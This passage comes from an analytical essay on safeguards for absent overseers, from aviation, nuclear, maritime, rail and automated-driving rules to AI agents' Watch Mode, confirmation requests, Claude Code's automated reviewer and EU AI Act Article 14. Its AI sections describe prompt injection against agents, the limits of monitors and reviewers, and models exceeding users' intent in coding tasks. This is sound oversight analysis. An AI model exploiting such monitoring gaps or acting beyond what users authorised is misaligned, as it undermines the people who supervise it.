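All of these figures date from 2000 or earlier. They show that a ban does not eliminate naps, though it may make them rarer. Pilots do use controlled rest where airlines allow it. In a 2004 study of 253 pilots, 53% had done so in the previous year. In another survey, of 35 managers and crew at operators with a controlled rest policy, 83% thought the policy had reduced uncontrolled napping. But the sample was small, and people who run or use a policy are not the best judges of whether it works.

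In Europe, allowing pilots to sleep has not solved the problem of sleepy pilots either. Daleo (2026), in *Survey*, writes that 76.8% of pilots in a 2026 survey for ECA reported falling asleep on duty at least once in four weeks, but Leff read the questionnaire and found that the figure also includes pilots whose heads nodded or who fought to keep their eyes open. The survey was a voluntary online poll with 7,198 responses (EconoTimes, *European Pilot Survey Finds Fatigue Often Goes Unreported*, 2026). Tired pilots may have been more likely to respond, and the unions that commissioned the poll want stricter limits on working hours.

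The same poll raises doubts about the reporting that is supposed to keep controlled rest exceptional. Boese (2026), in *ECA sieht kaum Fortschritte beim Ermüdungsmanagement der Airlines*, reports that when fatigue made pilots unfit to fly, only 37.2% usually declared it, while 24.2% flew without telling anyone. The main reason was fear of the employer's reaction. An airline whose pilots are afraid to report will see few naps in its records and may conclude that its schedules are fine.

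The stronger argument against the ban is that pilots already nap without a procedure. They may not agree on who is flying, nobody sets a time limit, and a pilot may take the controls right after waking. The FAA can reasonably ask for evidence that controlled rest works, but it should compare approved naps with the unapproved ones that already happen, as well as with a cockpit where both pilots stay awake.

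### One pilot alone for the cruise

Airlines now carry three or four pilots on flights where crew members take turns to sleep for several hours. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed extended minimum-crew operations, in which two pilots would fly the take-off, climb, approach and landing, but one would fly long stretches of the cruise alone while the other slept. *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025), from the American pilots' union ALPA, lists the arguments in favour as lower costs and longer sleep on board, which would allow longer flights.

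EASA commissioned a study of this arrangement. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) assessed its risks in *eMCO-SiPO Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, and a companion report covered flights with only one pilot on board. The study found too little evidence that either arrangement could be as safe as having two pilots in today's cockpits. According to AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025), current technology could not adequately make up for incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking.

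AFM.aero's headline overstates the finding. AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025) reports that EASA wants more research and new technology before it can recommend going ahead, which leaves the idea open for a redesigned cockpit. In practice, the plans have stalled. ALPA's *RCO Update* (2025) quotes the union's president recalling talk of an Airbus A350 flying with a reduced crew by 2026. ALPA campaigns against reduced crews, which would lower the number of pilots airlines need, but EASA's leaders have also said publicly that nobody has established an equivalent level of safety.

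Controlled rest carries some of the same risks as leaving one pilot alone for several hours, but it lasts about an hour and the resting pilot is within arm's reach. A crew can usually put off steps that need a cross-check for an hour. Over several hours, a lone pilot would probably have to change the route, deal with bad weather or respond to a fault without anyone to confirm each step.

The lone pilot might also need the toilet and, as ALPA points out, would then have to ask the resting colleague to take over. Under the controlled rest guidance, a pilot should not have sole control for 20 minutes after waking, so the lone pilot would have to wait that long or leave the aircraft to someone who may still be half asleep.

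## Rules for control rooms, nuclear weapons, ships, trains and cars

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires a senior operator in the control room whenever a reactor is running (10 CFR 50.54(m)). The supervisor must therefore find a replacement before going to the toilet, whereas an airline captain can leave the co-pilot alone at the controls. A second licensed person must be at the controls of any reactor that contains fuel, even during a shutdown. NRC's *Guidance on Being Operator at the Controls of a Nuclear Power Plant* (1976) already called for a licensed operator at the controls throughout operation.

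The AP1000, then a new reactor design, has a toilet and a kitchen at the back of its control room. The power company Duke Energy asked whether the senior operator could take a short personal break there without someone taking over. The NRC said no in its *Response to Public Comments for Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1194* (2008). Duke also suggested that the senior operator could keep in touch from the toilet or break area over an open phone line. The NRC rejected that too, quoting the rule and giving no further reason. The senior operator may walk around the control room, but only within sight or earshot of the operator at the controls, or within earshot of the alarms. An open phone line might carry the same sounds, so the refusal suggests that the NRC also cares how quickly the senior operator could reach the panels.

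This safeguard relies on a substitute, so it works only if enough licensed people are nearby. For a single running reactor, the same rule requires at least two senior operators and two operators on site in each shift. If one of them falls ill, the NRC's standard technical specifications let the shift run short for up to two hours while the plant brings in a replacement. That allowance applies only to the number of people on site and does not permit leaving the controls unattended. Operators at the controls may still be inattentive. The NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty.

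Newer reactor designs may need no human action to bring an accident under control. Part 53, a set of rules the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in March 2026, still requires their owners' staffing plans to provide enough licensed operators to monitor fuelled reactors continually and to keep somebody responsible for the plant at all times.

### A second person who understands the task

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorised people during any operation with a nuclear weapon, and both must be able to detect incorrect or unauthorised steps in the task. That is far more than EASA expects of a flight attendant in the cockpit, who mainly has to raise the alarm if the pilot collapses.

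The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) sets five conditions for each member of a team under its two-person concept. Each person must hold a certificate of personal reliability, know the task's safety requirements, be able to spot a wrong step promptly, have completed nuclear safety training, and be assigned to the task. Two people with only provisional reliability certificates cannot form a team. Anyone who sees a wrong step must act immediately to prevent or stop it, and must report it.

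The two jobs differ because they address different dangers. Most people would recognise a collapse, but the Air Force is guarding against mistakes and sabotage, and only somebody who knows the procedure can tell a technician who deliberately connects the wrong cable from one who is doing the job properly.

If only two people are present with a nuclear weapon, they must maintain the two-person concept, so neither may leave until authorised colleagues relieve them or they have secured the weapon. With three or more people, one may use a toilet out of the others' sight if it gives no access to the weapon and the others know where their colleague is and why. Team members may also lose sight of each other briefly when a task makes constant observation unsafe or physically impossible.

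U.S. Air Force personnel must report any occasion on which a lone person could have tampered with a nuclear weapon, even if nothing happened. A momentary breach does not count as a violation if nobody had that chance. The Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) aimed to ensure that a lone person could not perform a wrong act. The current instruction has a more modest aim, to minimise and detect opportunities for such an act, which is easier to defend when teams sometimes lose sight of each other.

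Securing a weapon or one of its critical parts puts it in a safe state. One approved way to store critical parts is in a reinforced vault or container with two locks that no single person can open and motion detectors that report to a staffed post elsewhere. The locks enforce the two-person concept when nobody is there.

Missile crews can rely on similar protections for most of a shift. Two officers are on duty in each launch control centre, and the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) lets one of them sleep. Both must be awake and able to detect an unauthorised act if any of several protections has lapsed. These conditions include:

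- an unlocked container with the authenticators inside (the materials for checking that an order is genuine)
- a possible leak of launch codes
- doubt about the seals on sensitive equipment
- an unsecured blast door
- a visitor in the launch centre, with a narrow exception for certain commanders
- the loss of monitoring by other launch centres.

The last condition matters because the crews also monitor each other from a distance. At least two launch centres in a squadron must normally be able to monitor each missile site and block a launch from it. If one centre could send a launch command that no other centre could block, someone must lock the missile's safety switch in the safe position by hand.

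The Air Force has also lengthened the time available for stopping a wrongful launch. A launch command from a single centre starts a timer of at least 30 minutes, so that crews elsewhere can notice the command and cancel it. This delay makes a sleeping officer less dangerous. Most rule-makers adjust monitoring to fit a given time before harm becomes irreversible (G in the earlier calculation), but here the designers set that time first.

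A two-person team does a catch-up review by inspecting the seals on launch equipment at every crew change, or every 24 hours if the crew stays on.

### Handing over an air traffic control position

Air traffic controllers change places while aircraft are still moving through their airspace, so the newcomer must absorb a situation that keeps changing. FAA's *Standard Operating Practice (SOP) for the Transfer of Position Responsibility* (2014) warns that major problems occur when controllers rely heavily on memory. It divides the handover, which controllers call a position relief briefing, into four steps:

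1. The incoming controller works through a checklist and reads the displayed status of equipment and procedures. The newcomer then watches the traffic, listens to the radio and matches aircraft to their flight information before telling the outgoing controller that the verbal briefing can begin.
2. The outgoing controller explains anything abnormal that the displays leave out, describes the traffic and reports which aircraft are in radio contact. The incoming controller asks questions until the situation is clear.
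3. The incoming controller states that he or she has taken responsibility. The outgoing controller releases the position and makes a mental note of the time.
4. Both check the result. The incoming controller verifies the information and the equipment, while the outgoing controller goes through the checklist and notes again, points out anything missing, and watches to see whether the newcomer needs help. The outgoing controller then signs the newcomer on and leaves.

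Much of the first step is silent reading, which keeps the conversation short and limited to recent changes. The third step sets the moment of transfer, so the two controllers should never each assume that the other is in charge. Both are responsible for making sure the briefing is complete. A revised version of the procedure is still in force. FAA's *Explanation of Changes* adds that controllers must keep the checklist on display throughout the briefing.

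The overlap in the fourth step briefly provides a substitute who already knows the situation, but the FAA sets no minimum length for the overlap. Bailey, Pounds and Scarborough report in *En Route Operational Errors* (2008) that the outgoing controller generally watches for less than 30 seconds. That may be long enough to correct a forgotten item, but it is too short to see whether the incoming controller carries out a plan that requires, for example, turning an aircraft ten minutes later.

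Bailey and colleagues studied operational errors, in which a controller's action or inaction lets aircraft get closer than the rules allow. An earlier study they cite found that each of the first three ten-minute periods after a change of controller accounted for about 15% to 18% of all errors. Their data on high-altitude and long-distance traffic, from June 2001 to June 2004, showed a similar pattern. The first ten minutes have long had the largest share of errors, despite repeated efforts to improve the handover briefing.

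These shares do not prove that the first minutes are the most dangerous. Every session has a first ten minutes, but many end before the sixtieth minute, so controllers spend more total time in the early periods. A fair comparison would use errors per hour worked at each stage. Controllers may also take over when traffic is heavy, which would raise the error rate even after a perfect briefing.

Bailey and colleagues give a good reason to doubt that a better checklist would be enough. They adapted a model of how an incoming controller builds a mental picture of the traffic. The newcomer should first understand the outgoing controller's plan, then project it forward and look for conflicts, and only then form a new plan. Someone who knows the sector well may skip the first step and rely on a general feel for the traffic. The recording of the briefing will still be complete, and nobody will know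 that the newcomer didn't understand the outgoing controller's plan.

The FAA's 2014 notice *Position Responsibilities* allows a controller to take a short break without relief only if no other controller is available and the one leaving is responsible for no aircraft. This safe state depends on traffic, and the controller has to choose when to leave. The rule offers no protection if a lone controller falls asleep, as one did in a Washington airport tower in 2011.

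The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, sets comparable rules for changing the watch on ships in its code on training and watchkeeping, the STCW Code. The officer of the watch, who is in charge of navigation during that period, may not leave the bridge until properly relieved. If the relieving officer seems unfit, the officer on duty must refuse to hand over and must notify the master (the ship's captain). The relieving officer must wait for their eyes to adjust to the dark before taking over, much as a rested pilot must wait for sleep inertia to pass. If the ship is manoeuvring to avoid a hazard, the officers must delay the handover until the manoeuvre is complete.

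### The alarm on a ship's bridge

An officer can follow all these rules at midnight and fall asleep at two. Ships therefore carry an absence check called a bridge navigational watch alarm system. IMO resolution MSC.128(75), adopted in 2002, specifies how it should work. The officer has to press a button or otherwise show activity at regular intervals. If the officer doesn't, the alarms escalate in stages:

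- The system stays silent for between 3 and 12 minutes after the last reset, depending on the setting. It then shows a visual warning on the bridge.
- After another 15 seconds, an alarm sounds on the bridge.
- After 15 seconds more, an alarm sounds where the master or a backup officer is.
- After a further 90 seconds, an alarm sounds for other crew members who are able to take corrective action. A larger ship may extend this delay to three minutes to give the master or backup officer time to reach the bridge.

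On ships other than passenger ships, the remote alarm may sound in all these places at once. The officer can also use the system to call for help, if the manufacturer included that function.

With the longest interval, if an officer alone on the bridge collapses just after a reset, the ship has no lookout for up to 12 and a half minutes before the alarm reaches the master. At 15 knots, the ship covers just over three nautical miles in that time. With the shortest interval, the distance is less than one nautical mile, but the officer has to reset the system four times as often.

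IMO anticipated several ways of defeating the alarm. The officer can reset it only from parts of the bridge with a proper view outside, so the master cannot silence it from a cabin. Holding the button down does not extend the quiet period. Only the master should be able to change the interval or switch the system off. SOLAS, the international convention on safety at sea, now requires the alarm on all passenger ships and on cargo ships of 150 gross tonnage or more, and the alarm must be switched on whenever the ship is under way at sea.

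A reset shows that someone was on the bridge and could press a button. The officer may still have been looking at a phone. The resolution also accepts signals from other equipment that registers the officer's physical activity and mental alertness, but a sensor that detects only movement does not show whether the person moving is keeping a lookout.

The alarm cannot control the ship, so if nobody responds at any stage, it keeps sounding while the ship holds its course and speed. This kind of safeguard works only if a substitute is close enough to help. That is usually a reasonable assumption on a ship, where the master sleeps a few steps or decks away.

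### Train brakes that apply themselves

Most trains have no second driver at hand to take over, so systems that detect an absent driver end by applying the brakes. The oldest type is the dead man's handle, a spring-loaded handle or pedal that the driver has to hold down. Releasing it cuts the power and stops the train.

The handle reliably detects a driver who lets go. A pedal version can fail if an unconscious driver's weight stays on it, and a driver who finds it tiring to hold down can wedge it with a heavy object. A driver who is asleep or daydreaming may also keep hold of the handle.

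Vigilance devices address part of this problem by requiring repeated actions. European Union Regulation 1302/2014, which sets technical rules for locomotives and passenger trains, requires a moving train to monitor the driver's use of pedals, buttons or other controls. The railway chooses a time limit between 5 and 60 seconds. If the driver does nothing for that long, or holds the same control in the same way beyond a set limit of at most a minute, the train brakes to a stop. It must warn the driver first. A wedged pedal will therefore stop the train.

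In Germany's version, Sifa, the driver holds down a pedal and must release it briefly at least every 30 seconds. If the driver doesn't, a lamp lights up, a warning sounds two and a half seconds later, and the emergency brake comes on two and a half seconds after that.

US rules tie the interval to the train's speed. Under 49 CFR 229.140, the alarm on a freight locomotive must sound after about 2,400 divided by the speed in miles per hour, in seconds, which is 40 seconds at 60 miles an hour and 80 seconds at 30. The train travels two-thirds of a mile in either case, so the formula in effect sets a distance. This suits a railway because the distance to the next signal or slower section of track is fixed, and a faster train has less time to react to it. Below 20 miles an hour, the interval is roughly two minutes.

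Drivers learn to reset these devices by reflex, which is their known weakness. After thousands of repetitions, pressing the button takes almost no thought, and a very drowsy driver can keep doing it without looking at the track. Shortening the interval may make this worse by giving the driver more practice. As a result, the device detects a driver who has collapsed or is deeply asleep but can miss one who is barely awake.

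On American devices, moving the throttle, braking or sounding the horn can restart the timer, so a busy driver may rarely hear the alarm or need to press the button. These actions are also better evidence of attention than pressing a button just to silence the device. The advantage disappears on long, quiet stretches, where the driver has nothing to adjust and is most likely to become drowsy.

### A car that asks for its driver

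The devices on ships and trains are designed for a monitor who should be watching all the time. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, allows the driver of a car to stop watching the road while the system is in control, but the driver must remain able to take over. The regulation dates from 2020 and limited such systems to 60 kilometres an hour until amendments adopted in 2022 raised the limit to 130. Countries including Japan and the members of the European Union have adopted it, but the United States has not.

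Before the system can take over, the driver must be in the seat, wearing a seat belt and available. The road must be closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The road requirements limit the system to places where driving is relatively simple and stopping is less dangerous.

The car then keeps checking the driver. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the belt, the car must issue a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand. It must also look for at least two separate signs of availability, each from the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, deliberate head or body movements, or use of the controls. If the car can't find two, it warns the driver immediately and issues a takeover request after at most 15 seconds of warning.

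A check that requires two signs is harder to pass by accident than one that requires pressing a single button. The driver also doesn't have to do anything extra, so no response can become a reflex. But blinking and sitting upright show only that a driver is awake. A driver absorbed in a film may pass every check without knowing anything about the traffic outside.

The car can also issue a takeover request because of its own limits. For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, it must issue the request early enough to stop before that point even if the driver never responds. For an unexpected event, it issues the request as soon as the system detects the problem. The warning must become more insistent within four seconds, and anything the driver was watching on the car's built-in screens switches off.

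The system keeps driving while it waits for the driver to take over. If the driver does not, the car may begin a minimum-risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request, unless the system or the vehicle has a severe fault. Manufacturers can allow the driver more time. If the driver responds by taking hold of the steering wheel, the system checks that the driver is attentive, for example that they are looking at the road or the mirrors, before it hands over control. This check takes the place of the declaration of readiness that the newcomer makes in an air traffic handover.

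During a minimum-risk manoeuvre, the car turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally in its own lane. It should aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, so stopping from 130 kilometres an hour takes at least nine seconds. The driver can still intervene. Once the car has stopped, it will not move off without the driver's input, and the driver has to restart the vehicle before using the system again.

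If a driver falls asleep just after showing the required signs of availability, the car may take 30 seconds to detect this, 15 to warn the driver and 10 to wait for a response. It might therefore not begin to stop for 55 seconds, in which time it would travel two kilometres at top speed. The car steers and brakes for itself throughout, whereas the same delay would be unacceptable in an ordinary car.

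Stopping is only approximately safe for a car, because a stationary car in a motorway lane is a hazard. This is why the regulation refers to minimum risk. When a train stops, the signalling system keeps other trains away from it. A ship that stops its engines still drifts and may lose the ability to steer near rocks or other vessels, so calling another officer makes more sense than stopping automatically. The default in each regime reflects what the system can safely do without anyone in charge and who is close enough to help.

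| Regime | Trigger | Time limit | Substitute | Default if nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reactor control room | A required operator wants to leave | None; relief comes first | Another suitably licensed operator | The operator stays |
| US nuclear weapon operation | A member of a two-person team wants to leave | None; relief or securing comes first | Another authorised person who can detect wrong acts | The team stays or secures the weapon |
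| US missile launch centres | One centre sends a launch command alone | At least 30 minutes to cancel it | Crews in other launch centres | The timer runs out and the command can take effect |
| US air traffic control | A controller goes off duty or takes a break | No fixed limit; the overlap usually lasts under 30 seconds | Incoming controller | The outgoing controller keeps the position |
| Ship's bridge | The officer does not reset the alarm | 3 to 12 minutes, then 30 seconds until the remote alarm | Master or backup officer, then other crew | Alarms continue and the ship sails on |
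| Train in the EU | The driver does nothing, or holds one control too long | 5 to 60 seconds for no action; at most 60 for one held control | None | The train brakes to a stop |
| US freight locomotive | The driver neither uses the controls nor resets the device | 2,400 ÷ speed in mph, in seconds, until the alarm | None | The train brakes to a stop |
| Car under UN Regulation 157 | The driver is absent, unbelted or unavailable, or the system reaches its limits | At least 10 seconds after the takeover request, barring a severe fault | None | The car turns on its hazard lights and stops |

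## How AI products and AI law treat an absent user

Operator, OpenAI's first browsing agent, looked at screenshots of web pages and used a cursor and keyboard to shop, make bookings and handle email. On certain websites, it paused whenever the user became inactive or left the page, and the user could resume the task on returning. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) calls this feature Watch Mode. Watch Mode checked for absence much like the alarm on a ship's bridge, but it could also stop the agent.

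### A pause when the user looks away

OpenAI wanted users to watch the agent on sites where a mistake could do more harm, such as email, where it might share something private. Watch Mode also gave some protection against prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in a message tricks an agent into following someone else's instructions. OpenAI tested Operator on 31 attack scenarios that had worked on earlier versions. Of these, 23% still worked on the finished model, compared with 62% without safeguards. OpenAI considered only one of the remaining cases truly concerning, and both Watch Mode and a separate automated monitor covered it.

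Operator also made mistakes when nobody was attacking it. OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or possibly severe: an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and a wrong item in a food order.

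Five errors are too few for a precise estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. At 5%, a user who handed over 20 tasks would have a 64% chance of at least one such error. OpenAI's main remedy was to have the agent ask for confirmation before it sent an email, completed a purchase or otherwise changed something in the outside world. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk by about 90%, which would lower the chance over 20 tasks to about 10%.

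That estimate looks optimistic. On a test set of 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. The estimate is so close to this figure that it seems to depend on users noticing almost every mistake they are asked about. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown, which is a reason to doubt that users would.

Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, applied Watch Mode for longer. Once the agent had used its browser in a sensitive setting, such as a logged-in email or bank account, Watch Mode stayed on for the rest of the run, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). This makes sense because an agent that has read someone's inbox could leak the contents on the next site it visits. In testing, the agent asked for 91.0% of the confirmations it should have, which OpenAI considered an underestimate because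 of flaws in the test. The figure was between 99.9% and 100% for financial transactions, high-stakes messages and changes to access permissions.

An agent asks for confirmation only if it recognises that an action is risky. Watch Mode instead switched on for certain kinds of site, so a user who was watching might notice a mistake that the agent had not asked about. But like the bridge alarm, Watch Mode could only test whether the user was active, not whether they were paying attention.

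### From watching to stepping away

OpenAI said at the launch of ChatGPT agent that it might revisit Watch Mode. Its web browser had a similar check. In *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, OpenAI promised that the agent would pause on sites such as those of financial institutions to make sure the user was watching. In June 2026, OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* still listed Watch Mode among the safeguards.

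Both products then closed. Atlas was due to stop working on 9 August 2026, and by September OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* page carried a notice that the agent was no longer available. OpenAI directed its users to ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks launched in July. The launch post, *ChatGPT for your most ambitious work*, promoted scheduled tasks that continue work on projects while the user is away from their computer and phone.

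ChatGPT Work has its own browser on a remote computer. In the July version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, a task stopped if a website required a password or a payment. On 25 August, OpenAI added support for signing in. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) invited users to "hand off a task and step away while it keeps working". According to the current version of the guide, a task can continue after the user closes the computer or turns off the phone, and it pauses only when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. The guide does not mention Watch Mode, and its examples include reconciling invoices and updating records in a user's accounting software.

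OpenAI has thus gone from requiring users to watch in sensitive logged-in settings to letting them leave an agent at work on signed-in websites. It now relies more on confirmations, but these have hardly improved. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, from July 2026, reports that the largest model in the series asked for 98% of the confirmations it should have for financial transactions, 99% for high-stakes messages and 93% overall. The tests may differ from those of 2025, so the small changes mean little. However, users no longer have to be present to notice the 7% of cases in which the agent fails to ask.

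By default, OpenAI's ChatGPT Work needs the user's approval before it visits a new website, though users can let an automated check of the address decide instead. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with monitoring for cases where an agent may have misread its instructions. In those cases, OpenAI may pause or stop the conversation until the user has reviewed it. Because this monitoring checks the agent's work, it can help whether or not the user is there, but only if it detects the problem.

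OpenAI's mobile app still checks whether the user is there when a voice conversation running in the background seems inactive, and ends the session if nobody responds. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reported that, in coding work, the model went beyond what users intended more often than its predecessor did. The company said it was important for users to supervise coding agents, particularly on long tasks, which are also the ones users most want to leave running.

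### When a request goes unanswered

Agents that ask for confirmation need a rule for when no answer comes. Microsoft has one in Copilot Studio, its tool for building workplace agents. In a preview feature, an agent that operates a computer can email a designated reviewer when it needs confirmation or information. The agent pauses while it waits, and the task stops if the reviewer has not replied by the deadline given in the email. OpenAI's guide to ChatGPT Work gives no time limit for that product's pauses.

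Microsoft tells customers not to rely on these requests as a fail-safe. An AI model determines when to send them, so it may not send one when a person would have wanted it to, may send an unnecessary one, or may request a password that the reviewer should not send by email.

Software can also treat silence as agreement. Nous Research's *Browser CDP Supervisor* describes the options for a related problem in Hermes, an AI agent that uses a web browser. Some web pages open a dialog box that blocks everything else until it gets a response, which in this case must come from the agent rather than a person. By default, Hermes waits 300 seconds for the agent, then dismisses the box and records the dismissal. A second setting immediately dismisses every box, and a third immediately accepts every box.

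Nous Research suggests automatically accepting dialog boxes that ask whether to leave a page, but the setting applies to every dialog box in the task. A user who chooses it to get past "Leave this page?" has also agreed in advance to any "Delete this record?" prompt that appears.

The default matters even more when the missing party is a person. Suppose an agent asks before 93% of the harmful actions it attempts, and the user is asleep. If no answer means no, only the 7% it doesn't ask about go ahead, which is safer than having an awake user who approves everything. If no answer means yes, 100% go ahead. Improving the agent so that it asks 99% of the time would cut the first figure to 1% but leave the second unchanged, because approving a request automatically after five minutes only delays the harm.

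The American missile system described earlier lets a lone launch command take effect if nobody cancels it, but crews elsewhere are on duty to cancel it, whereas a developer working alone has no such crew.

A single agent may also use different defaults for different questions. According to the *ChatGPT Agent* entry in the AI Agent Index, a research catalogue of AI agents, the agent could ask for feedback and, in some cases, carry on if the user gave none. For other steps, such as checking out a shopping basket, it needed the user's input. This division is reasonable if the agent sorts the questions correctly, but a user who has seen it wait for permission to buy something might wrongly expect it to wait every time.

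Stopping also has drawbacks. The user returns to unfinished work, and some tasks are worse half done than not started. For example, an agent that cancels one flight and then waits for permission to book another leaves its user without a seat. A pause is safe only at a suitable point in the task.

Developers can reduce these costs by choosing when the agent asks. In a June 2026 version of its guide for developers, OpenAI's *Computer use*, the company recommended that an agent do all the safe work it can and pause immediately before the first action that creates a risk outside the system. It sorted actions into three groups:

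- The user must take over for the last step of changing a password, or to get past a browser's security warning.
- The agent must ask immediately before it deletes data, sends a message, installs newly downloaded software or confirms a financial transaction.
- The user's original instructions can give enough permission for the agent to log in to a site, upload files or rename them.

The last group is the useful one for someone about to leave, because permission given at six in the evening can make a request at midnight unnecessary. OpenAI also advised grouping several risky actions into one request if they are imminent and well defined. An agent following this advice would ask about the cancellation and the new booking together, before giving up the first seat.

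### A reviewer in place of the user

In Claude Code's auto mode, an automated reviewer answers most requests that would otherwise wait for the user. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. In October, the company announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on those plans.

Many actions never reach the reviewer. Anthropic explains that Claude Code lets the agent read and search files without review because these actions change nothing. It also allows commands the user has specifically approved in advance, and edits to files inside the project. Anthropic says it exempts the edits because the user can examine them afterwards in the version control system, which records every change. Auto mode therefore depends on a catch-up review for these edits.

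Other actions go to the reviewer, including most commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. Users tired of the prompts have often given Claude Code blanket permission to run, say, any Python script. Auto mode ignores such permissions because they would let the commands that can do the most damage skip review.

The reviewer is an AI model that sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations so the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also withholds what the agent has read in files and on web pages, where an attacker might have planted instructions. A separate program scans that material and warns the agent about anything suspicious. This leaves the reviewer without some context. If the agent cancels job 123 and the user never mentioned that number, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked the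 number up or invented it.

Each review has up to two stages:

1. The model gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it sees no problem, the action goes ahead.
2. If the first stage objects, the model looks at the same information again and reasons through it before deciding.

The reviewer checks the action against more than twenty blocking rules, then a list of exceptions, and finally the user's request. The rules cover irreversible deletion, sending internal data elsewhere, weakening security and bypassing other people's review. A related request is not enough to authorise an action. If a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the software), the reviewer should block a mass deletion from the shared server, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

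The second stage makes the system usable overnight. In Anthropic's tests on its employees' work, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. The agent in the earlier example, which takes 1,680 actions in fourteen hours, would face about seven mistaken blocks with both stages. It would reach twenty in about two hours with only the first.

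When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route without trying to get around the objection. To limit how long the reviewer stands in for the user, Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If it is running in a mode with no way to ask, it ends the process. Either way, the agent stops in a safe state if the user is away.

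Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve certain actions, above all sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants such an action done has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Administrators can add further prohibitions. The reviewer may still approve a prohibited action by mistake, because it first has to recognise, for example, that a command would send secrets out. A fixed rule that rejects a particular command doesn't require such judgement, but it misses other commands with the same effect. Anthropic reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, use both methods, blocking the most dangerous commands in their settings and leaving the rest to the reviewer.

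Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on, and does not present auto mode as a replacement for careful human review. An engineer at the software company Gusto switches out of auto mode for this work and checks each action manually. A manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people.

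A Nuro engineer described leaving an agent to work from ten at night until five in the morning and returning to find three proposed changes to the software. Anthropic chose customers like Nuro to promote its product, so their satisfaction is weak evidence of safety. The way they divide the work is more informative. Nuro gives its overnight agents tasks with a measurable score, and a person reviews the results in the morning, though a mistake that the automated reviewer misses can still do damage before then.

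### What an audit of public documents can show

Anthropic and Microsoft publish unusually specific accounts of when their agents stop. In the audit described earlier, Shi and DiFranzo looked for this kind of information in 63 public documents and counted how often it was clear, partial, unclear or missing.

| Safeguard | Clear | Partial | Unclear | Visibly absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring records | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
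| Escalation to someone else | 7 | 43 | 10 | 3 |
| Placement of checkpoints | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Independent validation | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Recovery | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |

A statement that a human was in the loop counted as "partial" rather than "clear" unless the document explained when the person stepped in and for which actions. A model checking its own work did not automatically count as independent validation. Retrying a failed task did not count as recovery, because a second attempt does not retract an email that the first one sent.

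Much of the gap between safeguards depends on counting only clear descriptions. Clear descriptions of monitoring records outnumber those of checkpoints 37 to 6, but with partial descriptions included, the counts are 60 and 46. Most documents mentioned some form of review or recovery but left out the details a user would need before walking away. One person did the main coding, and Shi and DiFranzo report no check by a second, so another reader might have separated clear from partial descriptions differently.

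The pattern also appeared in the 17 documents that were not research papers, which included technical manuals and governance frameworks. Nine of them clearly described monitoring records, one clearly described checkpoints, and none clearly described recovery. Most of the documents were research papers, and researchers usually write to explain what an agent can do, but that may not be the only reason for the pattern.

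An audit of public documents misses any controls that companies keep private. It also cannot show whether a published control works, and Shi and DiFranzo do not claim that theirs does. OpenAI's public description of Watch Mode, for example, did not include how often it detected that a user had wandered off. Their audit also had no category for what an agent does when a request goes unanswered, so a product could get full marks for a well-placed checkpoint that approves the action after five minutes without a response.

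### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Lawmakers could require companies to settle such questions. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, comes closest in Article 14, on human oversight, which applies only to high-risk systems. These include AI for uses listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and identifying people by their faces, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. An agent that edits software overnight does not become high-risk merely because nobody is watching, but it might if an employer used it to rank applicants.

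Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its degree of autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
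- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 26 also requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

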